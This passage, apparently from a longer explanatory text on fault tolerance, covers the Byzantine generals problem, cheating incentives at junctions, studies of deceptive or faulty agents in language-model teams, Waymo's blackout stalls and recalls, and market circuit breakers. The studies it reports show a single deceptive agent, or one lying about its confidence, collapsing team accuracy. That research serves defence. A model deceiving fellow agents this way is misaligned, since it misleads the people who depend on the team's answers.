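2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

With one commander, two lieutenants and one traitor, no procedure can meet both. The table shows two situations that lieutenant 1 might be in.

| Traitor | Commander's order to lieutenant 1 | Commander's order to lieutenant 2 | What lieutenant 2 tells lieutenant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
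| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | "He said retreat" |
| Commander | Attack | Retreat | "He said retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages in both rows. If lieutenant 2 is the traitor, the commander is loyal and lieutenant 1 has to attack. Since he cannot tell the rows apart, he also has to attack when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to follow his own order to retreat, in case lieutenant 1 is lying. So when the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

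Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two each still have two true copies and one false one. If the commander sends three different orders, the lieutenants all have the same three orders after exchanging them, so they make the same choice, retreating by default if there is no majority.

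Coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 participants, so four for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. The proof turns any solution with fewer participants into a solution for three generals, by having each of the three play the parts of about a third of the larger group. A safe decision also takes time, because some messages must first pass through *m* other lieutenants.

Lamport and colleagues show that if messages carry signatures nobody can forge, the limit disappears and a solution exists for any number of traitors. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent a retreat order from a loyal commander. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other and see that he is the traitor.

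The formula's usefulness depends on how accurate the estimate of *m* is. A system of seven computers can tolerate two that fail independently. But if all seven run the same software, one bug may affect them all, and this common-cause failure leaves no majority to rely on.

### Agreement does not make a report true

I-SIG had the signed messages that make the Byzantine generals problem easy, and one car still misled it. The car has the commander's role, sending its report to any number of computers. They can confirm that they all received the same signed message and still agree on a false position for the car.

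Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their procedures can guarantee only that every processor uses the same value. For an important input they recommend several separate devices, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system. The processors still need the generals' procedure, because they must all work from the same set of readings.

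Separate devices help only if they don't rely on the system they are checking, as the signallers' screen on the Cambrian lines relied on the program that had failed. A stop-line detector is a better check on a car's radio because it senses whether a vehicle is over it.

### When breaking the rules pays

Designers can discourage defection by changing what an agent gains from it. Some conventions need no enforcement. For example, a driver who keeps left where everyone else keeps right gains nothing and may die. Under other conventions, any participant would gain by being the only one to break the rule.

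Suppose two cars approach a junction that lets urgent trips go first, and each car reports whether its own trip is urgent. Neither trip is urgent. The table gives invented waiting times, in seconds, for one of the cars.

| | Other car honest | Other car lies |
|---|---|---|
| This car honest | 10 | 18 |
| This car lies | 4 | 14 |

Lying saves a car 6 seconds if the other car is honest and 4 seconds if it lies, so a car that minimizes its own wait lies either way. Each car then waits 14 seconds, compared with 10 if both were honest.

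If the operator catches a lie with probability *q* and imposes a penalty worth *F* seconds, the average penalty for a lie is *qF* seconds. Honesty is the better choice in every case only if *qF* is greater than 6. The penalty must therefore be more than 120 seconds if the operator catches one lie in twenty, or more than 12 seconds if it catches half.

A penalty slightly too small to deter all lying can leave one car lying and the other honest. With a 100-second penalty and one lie in twenty caught, *qF* is 5 seconds, so a car gains by lying if the other is honest but not if the other also lies. The liar then loses 9 seconds on average and the honest car waits 18. This outcome is stable because neither can do better by switching.

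Repeated dealings can replace some of the enforcement. If the honest car responds to a lie by lying at every later meeting, the liar gains 6 seconds once and loses 4 at each meeting after that. The liar then comes out ahead only if the two will meet fewer than 1.5 more times on average. Two delivery fleets that share a depot will meet far more often than that, but unrelated cars at a city junction probably won't. The threat also requires each car to recognise the other. Certificates help by identifying which car to penalise, though they cannot show that a report is true.

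Visible rules make *q* large with little effort. Anyone on the pavement can see a car cross on red, and its driver knows that. A false claim of urgency looks exactly like a true one, and catching it takes both the message log and some knowledge of the trip. Running a red light is also dangerous, which deters drivers even when nobody is watching. If automated cars reliably brake for anyone who pushes in, they remove part of that danger and make pushing in more attractive.

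Penalties have no effect on a broken sensor. They also may not deter a saboteur who wants something other than a faster trip. Chen and colleagues mention blocking the routes to a business competitor as a possible motive, and someone with that aim would not care about losing two minutes at a junction. Reid and colleagues expect misaligned incentives to cause new failures once several organisations deploy AI agents in a shared environment, because no single organisation can then control all the agents.

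### One bad agent in a team of language models

In a team of language-model agents, one agent's message is often all the next agent knows about the work so far. Several experiments have measured what happens when that message is wrong.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent at a time into six existing team designs, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Performance fell by 23.7 percent in chains, where each agent hands its work to the next, and by 10.5 percent in flat teams, where agents talk as equals. It fell by 5.5 percent in hierarchical teams, where a senior agent typically compares several answers. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams, 12.1 and 9.2 percent for two ways of adding errors, but the ranking of the team structures was the same for both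 models. Performance fell most in writing code and least in translation.

Some of the errors were obvious. In one case, an agent rejected faulty code, then accepted the same code when it came back with a comment that the bug had been fixed.

A later experiment reversed the ranking. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the agents honest but dropped, truncated or corrupted the messages between them in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams still completed 53.0 percent of the affected tasks, while chains and hierarchical teams completed about 3 percent.

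The two studies use the same names for different arrangements. In the hierarchical teams that did well in Huang and colleagues' study, the senior agent had more than one answer to compare. In the hierarchical teams that did badly in Zhou and colleagues' study, evidence reached the final decision-maker by only one route, while their flat team had a second, direct route. When the damage occurred before the two routes separated, the flat team's advantage shrank to less than one percentage point. An independent second route seems to matter more than the team's shape. It also mattered more than the choice of model. On the same set of damaged runs, switching to the flat layout fixed 19 to 27 percent of failures, compared with less than 5 percent for switching models.

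The remedies in that study followed the same pattern. Resending a lost message worked every time, but if a message was truncated or corrupted, resending it only repeated the bad evidence, so the team had to make a fresh observation. The researchers then let the corruption spread further and counted how many of 18 runs succeeded.

| What the corruption reached | Chain | Chain with checks and fresh observation | Flat | Flat with checks and fresh observation |
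|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first handover only | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The handover and the recovery messages | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every route | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows a common-cause failure, and no amount of checking helped. About a fifth of the failures with complete detection records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. For truncated messages, the share was 76.2 percent.

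Deception is especially effective when agents depend on one another's reports. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, split a text among agents in a layered team of seven and had a final agent answer questions about it without seeing any of it. The team scored 92.8 percent. With one deceptive agent in the middle layer, it scored 44.3 percent, not much better than the 37.9 percent the final agent scored by guessing without the text or any help. This was the most severe case they found. They report that defences partly inspired by the Venetian Republic's voting system recovered most of the loss.

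Some designs ask each agent how confident it is and give more weight to the confident ones, so an agent can gain influence by lying about its confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this with teams of seven in which one agent gave poor answers and always claimed full confidence. On 30 common-sense questions, the accuracy of the strong honest agents fell from 85 to 17 percent. In their alternative, each agent scores the messages it receives, discards up to three that it rates below its own answer, and revises its answer. Accuracy then fell only from 83 to 82 percent. This method requires 91 model calls for a team of seven over six rounds, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

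The method also held up with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, on competition mathematics. Four honest agents started at 100 percent accuracy and faced three dishonest ones. They finished at 93 percent when they scored messages themselves and at 10 percent when they trusted stated confidence. The generals' formula requires at least ten participants to withstand three traitors, and this team had seven. But the formula applies to participants who have only one another's messages to go on, and an agent that can work through a mathematics problem has its own evidence about the answer. Lee and colleagues note that the protection depends on this ability, and that an overconfident agent may discard correct messages and keep its own mistake.

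That may also explain a more optimistic result. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that language-model teams kept performing well when six of seven members were malicious. But according to Lee and colleagues, the method relies on honest statements of confidence, and the mathematics test used ten hand-picked problems.

Agents do worse when there is no right answer to check, even when all of them are honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on any one of the numbers they had started with. Only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded. Merely mentioning that saboteurs might be present cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent. Real saboteurs mostly caused the group to run out of time and seldom led it to a wrong number. Running out of time is less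 dangerous than settling on a wrong number if the system can stop safely, as when every car waits at a junction.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, improved agreement in a similar game with a simple filter from classical control theory. Before choosing a number, each of 15 honest agents ignores the highest and lowest values it received, as many at each end as there are saboteurs. With two or four saboteurs, the filter raised agreement from 0–80 percent, depending on the settings, to 90–100 percent. Overestimating the number of saboteurs did no harm. The model was small, each setting had ten trials, and the saboteurs pushed towards the extreme values that the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur could get past the filter by staying within the range of honest values.

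## Driverless cars when traffic signals fail or police take over

Many of the systems described so far stop when they are uncertain. Waymo's driverless taxis did this at junctions where the traffic lights had failed during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and some blocked an ambulance, fire crews and buses. Waymo's cars rely on traffic lights much as human drivers do, so the blackout tested their fallback for a missing signal. It offers little evidence about junctions designed to work without lights.

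### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers of PG&E, the local electricity company. The main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Many traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city, and police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions.

Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then takes turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation that it may go. The request goes over a wireless link to Waymo's remote assistants, who advise the car but do not steer it. The car waits until they answer.

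The times below come mostly from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Waymo (2026) submitted one in January, and the city's transport agency replied in February with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
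| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 pm | The city sends crews to a building fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of the fire units |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
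| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time |

Suspending the service stopped new trips, but it did not clear the streets of cars that were already waiting.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stop a car could not end without outside help. In over 96 percent of cases, though, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest by hand, and SFCTA, the county transport authority, counted 63 of these retrievals. Waymo cautions that the 1,593 stops include routine delays, such as a congested merge. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings.

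The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures too low because its staff prioritized responding to the emergency over recording incidents. It also says the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

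### How the questions piled up

The problem varied even within a single trip. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) quotes the account of a passenger, Michele Riva, who said his car kept moving through quieter streets but stopped a minute from his destination, at a crowded junction with dead lights where many people were crossing. He spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support, then got out and walked.

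Waymo told a US senator's inquiry in early 2026 that it has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one person for every 43 cars, which can be enough if cars rarely need help. Waymo's filing does not give how many requests come in per minute or how long each takes to answer, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

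Suppose 800 cars are working in a city. On a normal evening, each sends a request for help about once every 100 minutes, so staff receive 8 requests a minute and can answer 20. In a blackout, each moving car sends a request once every 20 minutes. Staff then receive 40 requests a minute, so the queue at first grows by 20 cars a minute.

The queue grows more slowly as it lengthens because waiting cars send no new requests. Once 400 cars are waiting, the 400 still moving send 20 requests a minute, which is exactly what the staff can answer. The queue then stays at 400, and each car in it waits 20 minutes.

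| Invented case | Requests per minute at first | Useful answers per minute | Cars standing still in the end | Wait for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal evening, 800 cars | 8 | 20 | Very few | Short |
| Blackout, cars ask every 50 minutes | 16 | 20 | Few | Short |
| Blackout, cars ask every 20 minutes | 40 | 20 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Same blackout, 1,600 cars | 80 | 20 | 1,200 | 60 minutes |
| Same blackout, 1,600 cars and twice the staff | 80 | 40 | 800 | 20 minutes |
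| Same blackout, 800 cars, a quarter of answers wasted | 40 | 15 | 500 | 33 minutes |

The second and third rows differ only in how often a car sends requests, but there is almost no delay in one, while half the fleet stops in the other. A fleet can therefore cope with an outage for hours and then jam quickly when its cars become somewhat less confident. This fits Waymo's account of the day, in which its cars met dark signals from about noon but had no notable trouble until about five o'clock. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the requests increased as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

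In this model, the original staff can keep 400 cars moving, whatever the size of the fleet, and the rest wait in the queue. If the company hires staff in proportion to the fleet, half the cars still stand idle. To avoid this, it has to hire enough staff to handle the rate of requests in an emergency, or reduce the number of requests each car sends.

The last row allows for cars that block one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed this in pictures of the blackout and discussed it in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an analysis published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. If a Waymo car is stuck behind another, telling it to go achieves nothing until somebody deals with the car in front. Staff would have to answer requests in the right order, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Smith suggested, explicitly as speculation, that poor methods of sorting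 and assigning requests could make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would.

### One question from every car at once

In the invented example, each of the 800 cars has a 1 percent chance of needing help in any given minute. If the cars run into trouble independently, the staff will receive more than 18 requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of minutes. A company that plans for ordinary days may therefore think that a team that can answer 20 is more than adequate.

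A blackout breaks the assumption that driverless cars fail independently. Hundreds of cars face the same problem at the same time, and because they run the same software, they tend to respond in the same way. In a common-cause failure, the outage that disabled the traffic signals also overloaded the staff who were the cars' fallback.

Human drivers also make mistakes at dark junctions, and some drive straight through. But a hesitant driver can look around and decide, without waiting for the same 70 people to help a few hundred other drivers first. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that the company's cars in San Francisco, which had human drivers on board, were unaffected.

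City dispatchers called Waymo's telephone line for emergency crews 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the surge in requests from its cars. City supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared the wait with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. The mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive.

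Waymo described the blackout as a novel challenge. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, called the failure "entirely foreseeable". He told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and that the problem was how the company managed its operations. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, pointed out that California often loses power.

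The evidence mostly supports the critics. Waymo may never have seen so many dark signals at once, but it knew about dark signals and its dependence on remote staff. During another city emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. Waymo wrote that it had adopted the confirmation checks early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. The fleet has kept growing, and the recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 cars.

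### If the mobile network fails as well

The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and several experts suspected at the time that cars had lost contact with the remote staff. In its later accounts, Waymo blamed the backlog of requests and did not mention lost connections. Most cars eventually drove off, but they would have done so under either explanation, once a late answer arrived or a lost connection returned.

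In the invented example, cars get no answers from remote staff once the network fails. If each car requests help at random, once every 20 minutes on average, about 63 percent of them will be standing still after 20 minutes and 95 percent after an hour. Adding staff makes no difference, because even staff on another continent, who are safe from a local power cut, depend on the same local connection to the car.

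Where the car waits for an answer then matters, because a car stopped in the middle of a junction holds up everybody behind it, whereas a parked car inconveniences only its passenger. A car that cannot continue should reach a state that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set minimum requirements for this state. A car that pauses in a moving lane, in a way that a human driver would not, has arguably failed to reach it. In Smith's view, such a car may not deserve to be classified as one that needs no human to take over.

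Waymo changed its software after the blackout. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and the company can mark a region as having lost power. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Jain told the hearing cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights.

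This change should work well if the same event happens again, because halving the number of questions from cars helps as much as doubling the staff who answer them, and takes effect sooner. But it removes only one kind of question, and after an earthquake cars might also need help with rubble, smoke or crowds in the road. The company also has to notify the cars of the outage, so the change may not help if the network fails first.

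Koopman and Matthew Wansley, a law professor at the Cardozo School of Law, want companies to practise for such emergencies. Koopman proposed mock disasters at Waymo's test sites with city officials present, and Wansley said regulators should require simulations. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that become more demanding as a fleet grows, and exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. The commission's staff later asked Waymo how it protects riders during disruptions, and the company supplied its procedures in May 2026 (CPUC 2026).

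### When people give directions and the car does not follow

When the lights fail at a junction, a police officer may take over, and both human drivers and driverless cars must obey the officer. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to follow directions from people, or the signs and cones that people had put out. These cars went ahead despite human guidance, whereas the cars in the blackout had waited too long for it.

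The best official account of the earlier incidents is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to the report, the software may not have recognised the construction zones, or it may have given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

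A car that misses the cones has a different fault from one that sees them but ranks them below something else, and needs a different fix. Waymo's update addressed both faults and also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The company recalled 3,871 cars, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update four days later.

The problem came back, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. People outside the company don't know how many closures its cars handled correctly, so they can't calculate a failure rate or tell how much the June update helped.

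A day after the last three incidents, a Waymo car met a *traffic break*, in which a highway patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody behind it can pass. This clears the road ahead for crews to remove debris or deal with an accident. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls finding it confusing at first but slowing down anyway, because an officer swerving with lights on clearly did not want anyone to pass. The Waymo car moved onto the shoulder and tried to get past, until the police blocked its way.

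Hogan doubts that the car would have hit anyone, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding obstacles. The danger is that people working ahead may believe the road is empty. A traffic break protects them only if every driver behind it complies.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that repeated incursions into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). The department also considered the traffic break and noted that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrections. The ban stands until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide days later, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

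Waymo then filed two recalls on 19 November, described in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo's only remedy by the end of the month was to keep its cars off freeways. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had already finished the update for this second problem on 6 November.

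The second fault, according to Rivers, was that the recalled cars could stop for a hand signal and then fail to stay stopped. A red light stays on for as long as drivers must stop, but an officer's raised hand may last only a second, and the driver has to remember it if a truck then hides the officer from view.

Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus, then set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The lights were visible throughout, so a lost view cannot explain every case of this kind. The regulator has since opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix worked, because most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was installed.

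Cars that run identical software share its flaws, and one flaw sent seven cars into construction zones in one day. But they can also be corrected together, faster than any authority could correct several thousand human drivers. A single decision took the whole fleet off the freeways, and the June update reached every affected car within two weeks.

The remedies for the two kinds of failure can conflict. After the blackout, Waymo wanted its cars to cross dark junctions more decisively and with fewer requests for remote help. After the collision, it needed them to hold back for as long as an officer wanted. Both requirements apply at a dark junction with an officer in the middle. The car has to notice the officer before it takes its turn, and it may no longer have a remote assistant to point the officer out. Testing each change separately would not show how a car behaves in that situation.

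### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo's main reply to doubts about safety is its crash record. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, a Fortune article from November 2026, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At the San Francisco hearing, the company put the reduction at 88 percent for crashes in the city that caused serious injury or worse.

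These figures are averages over all miles driven, and very few of those miles are driven during a citywide emergency. If each of the 829 cars in the blackout had driven 50 miles in the affected area, they would have covered about 41,000 miles, or 0.015 percent of the 270 million. Even if their crash rate had been ten times its usual level that day, the overall rate would have risen by about 0.14 percent, too little to change the headline figure.

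Much of the harm would not appear in crash statistics. They would not count a car that delays an ambulance by 40 minutes, or one that drives past road workers in a closed lane without touching anyone. An average also doesn't show whether failures happen at the same time. A yearly total of 100 stalled cars could mean a small local delay on each of 100 evenings, or 100 cars stalled in the same district on one evening, which can block the routes that fire crews need.

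The blackout does not refute the 82 percent figure. Human drivers were stuck in the same gridlock, and there is no comparable count of how often they blocked emergency vehicles. A city could reasonably decide that fewer injuries every day are worth an occasional jam, but it would first need to know how many driverless cars stop in an emergency, where, and for how long.

San Francisco has only part of this information. Waymo at first refused to give even the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the total three weeks later, but at the March hearing its representatives would not say how long the cars had obstructed traffic. SFMTA has asked the commission to reject such confidentiality claims for stops on public roads.

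## Trading without a human floor, and the pauses that were put back

Stock exchanges handed most of their trading to software well before driverless taxis reached city streets, and they keep better records. Failures in these markets are unusually well documented because US regulators can establish, to the second, which account bought or sold what. After one of the worst failures, in 2010, regulators put automatic pauses back into a system that had become faster by removing delays.

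### What people on the floor did

Decades ago, every trade on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) took place between people on its trading floor. *Specialists*, now called designated market makers, each handled certain stocks. A specialist quoted a price for buying a stock and a slightly higher price for selling it. The gap between the two, called the *spread*, is a cost to everyone else who trades. Specialists had to keep trading orderly, so when sellers far outnumbered buyers, they bought with their own money or paused trading while they looked for other buyers.

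*Floor brokers* carried out clients' orders. They learned who else wanted to trade by bargaining with the specialists and one another. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020) quotes the view that brokers gain useful intelligence simply by "hanging out with the other traders".

An electronic market replaces the bargaining with a list of orders, called the *order book*. A program matches each new order with the best price on the other side, then the next best, until the order is filled. Suppose buyers are offering $25.00 for 300 shares, $24.98 for 200 and $15.00 for 500, and someone sends an order to sell 700 shares at any price. The program sells 300 at $25.00, 200 at $24.98 and the last 200 at $15.00 in a fraction of a second. A specialist would have been expected to step in before the price fell to $15.00, or at least to wait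 before filling the rest of the order.

The NYSE kept its floor but let software handle more and more of the trading. By early 2020 about 80 percent of its volume was electronic, and the number of floor brokers had fallen from about 2,000 to a few hundred. Other US stock exchanges had no floor.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the flash crash is a joint report by the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) quote the report's timeline and add their own analysis of the trading records. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

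| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 pm | The program sells about 35,000 contracts, and the price falls 5.1 percent |
| 2:45:28 pm | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1 percent of the number at the start of the day, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 pm | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon begins to recover |
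| 2:40 to 3:00 pm | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 pm | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price, as are most stocks |

The fund wanted protection against a fall in shares it already owned. Its program aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale took. This rule makes the program sell slowly in a quiet market, but faster when traders in a panic pass the same contracts back and forth, because that also raises volume.

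If the program kept to its target when it sold 35,000 contracts in 13 and a half minutes, about 29,000 contracts were changing hands across the market each minute. Volume during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. At the earlier pace, the program would have needed almost four hours to sell all 75,000. A floor broker with the same order would probably have stopped when buyers disappeared, or telephoned the client.

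High-frequency traders, firms whose programs react within milliseconds, at first bought some of the contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that such firms often take the last contracts available at the best price just before the price moves, then post new offers at the next price. In a calm market this only speeds up small price changes. On 6 May, with prices already falling, it pushed them down faster and made it riskier for others to stay in the market and buy. The researchers conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. They could not directly measure how much this behaviour costs slower traders, because the CFTC closed academic access to the data after their first results. Their study and the official report are not independent, because the report's account of what set off the crash drew partly on an early version of their analysis.

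It is less certain how much the five-second pause helped. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, testified that same month that futures and stocks had fallen almost in step until the pause, after which futures stopped falling and stocks, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. This suggests the pause helped, but CME was defending its own product, and one event cannot show what would have happened without the pause. FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* quotes a competing explanation for the slump in stocks, that traders stopped buying shares because they could not hedge (offset their risk) in the futures market. If that is right, a pause in one market can harm another that stays open.

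Stocks had some protection from the "time out" mechanisms of individual exchanges, which the SEC chair discussed in testimony in May 2010. The NYSE used the floor's oldest safeguard that afternoon, slowing electronic trading in many stocks so that its market makers could look for buyers, but computers routed orders to other exchanges that did not slow down. A market-wide halt also existed, but according to the SEC, the rules at the time required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, another share index, which fell only about 9 percent.

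### How trading halts work now

Within weeks of the crash on 6 May 2010, the SEC approved pauses for single stocks that applied on every exchange at once. Exchanges later replaced these pauses with price bands. In 2013 they also lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts and began measuring declines by the S&P 500, which had been down more than 8 percent at its low on the day of the crash. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out the current rules.

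| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm to the 4 pm close |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Halt of at least 15 minutes | No halt |
| 13 percent | Halt of at least 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20 percent | Markets close for the day | Markets close for the day |

Each of the first two halts can happen only once a day. After either one, every stock reopens with an auction, which collects orders and finds one price for them. On the NYSE's electronic sister exchange, Arca, software looks for a price within set limits. If it finds none, it widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. On the NYSE itself, a market maker may run the auction by hand when conditions call for human judgement, even if this takes longer than 15 minutes.

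Single stocks have price bands. LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), from the exchanges' joint body for the bands (the initials stand for "limit up/limit down"), gives the example of a large company's stock with a reference price of $25.00, normally the average over the previous five minutes. The band for such a stock is 5 percent either way:

1. *Limits.* No trade may take place below $23.75 or above $26.25.
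2. *Waiting.* If the lowest price that any seller asks drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Buyers can still take the shares at that price.
3. *Pause.* If nobody has bought those shares and the sellers have not withdrawn them after 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops everywhere for five minutes.

Smaller companies' stocks priced above $3 have bands of 10 percent. Cheaper stocks have wider bands, and many bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day, when trading is heavy.

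In the earlier order-book example, the matching program would now sell 500 shares and refuse to sell the last 200 at $15.00. But the bands move with the price, so they limit only how fast a stock falls. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1 percent. A stock that loses 1 percent a minute is therefore never more than about 3.5 percent below its reference price, and could lose 10 percent in ten minutes without touching a 5 percent band. At 2 percent a minute, it would soon hit the limit. The only safeguard against slow falls is the market-wide halt, which acts only if the whole index falls.

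These pauses are routine. Only 11.1 percent of the 15-second countdowns ended in a pause, but there were still 10,763 pauses in 2025, about 43 per trading day and 22.5 percent more than in 2024. Exchanges and traders therefore get daily practice at reopening individual stocks. Market-wide halts are rare, though there were four in March 2020 as the pandemic spread.

### Whether halts speed up selling

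Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts. Suppose an investor thinks that waiting ten minutes will bring 10 cents more per share if the market stays open, but that being locked in by a halt would cost a dollar per share. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a halt is below about 9 percent. As the price nears the level that triggers a halt, a halt becomes more likely, more investors sell, and their selling pushes the price closer to that level. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

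The best-known case is from China in January 2016. New rules paused trading for 15 minutes when an index of large stocks fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day when it fell 7 percent. On 7 January the index fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of the open. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent in only a minute or two. The authorities suspended the rules that evening, after four trading days, two of which had ended early.

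China's thresholds were badly placed. After the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would stop investors from selling until the next day, so they faced an obvious and serious risk of being locked in. The US thresholds are six and seven points apart, and on none of the four days in March 2020 did the fall reach 13 percent. That is better than China's result but doesn't disprove the magnet effect, because prices may still have fallen faster on the way to 7 percent than they would have without a halt. Most 15-second countdowns end without a pause, but that doesn't disprove the effect either, because it shows what happens at the limit and not how the price got there.

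Investors expect to lose less from a short pause than from a long one, so they have less reason to rush. This fits the proposal by Kirilenko and colleagues for brief pauses followed by an auction, in which being fast brings no advantage. The NYSE objected instead to the number of halts, arguing in 2020 on a web page headed "New Data Confirms Stocks Trade Better on the NYSE" that too many frustrate investors and can distort prices. It also pointed out that its own stocks had fewer halts than those listed on its rival Nasdaq.

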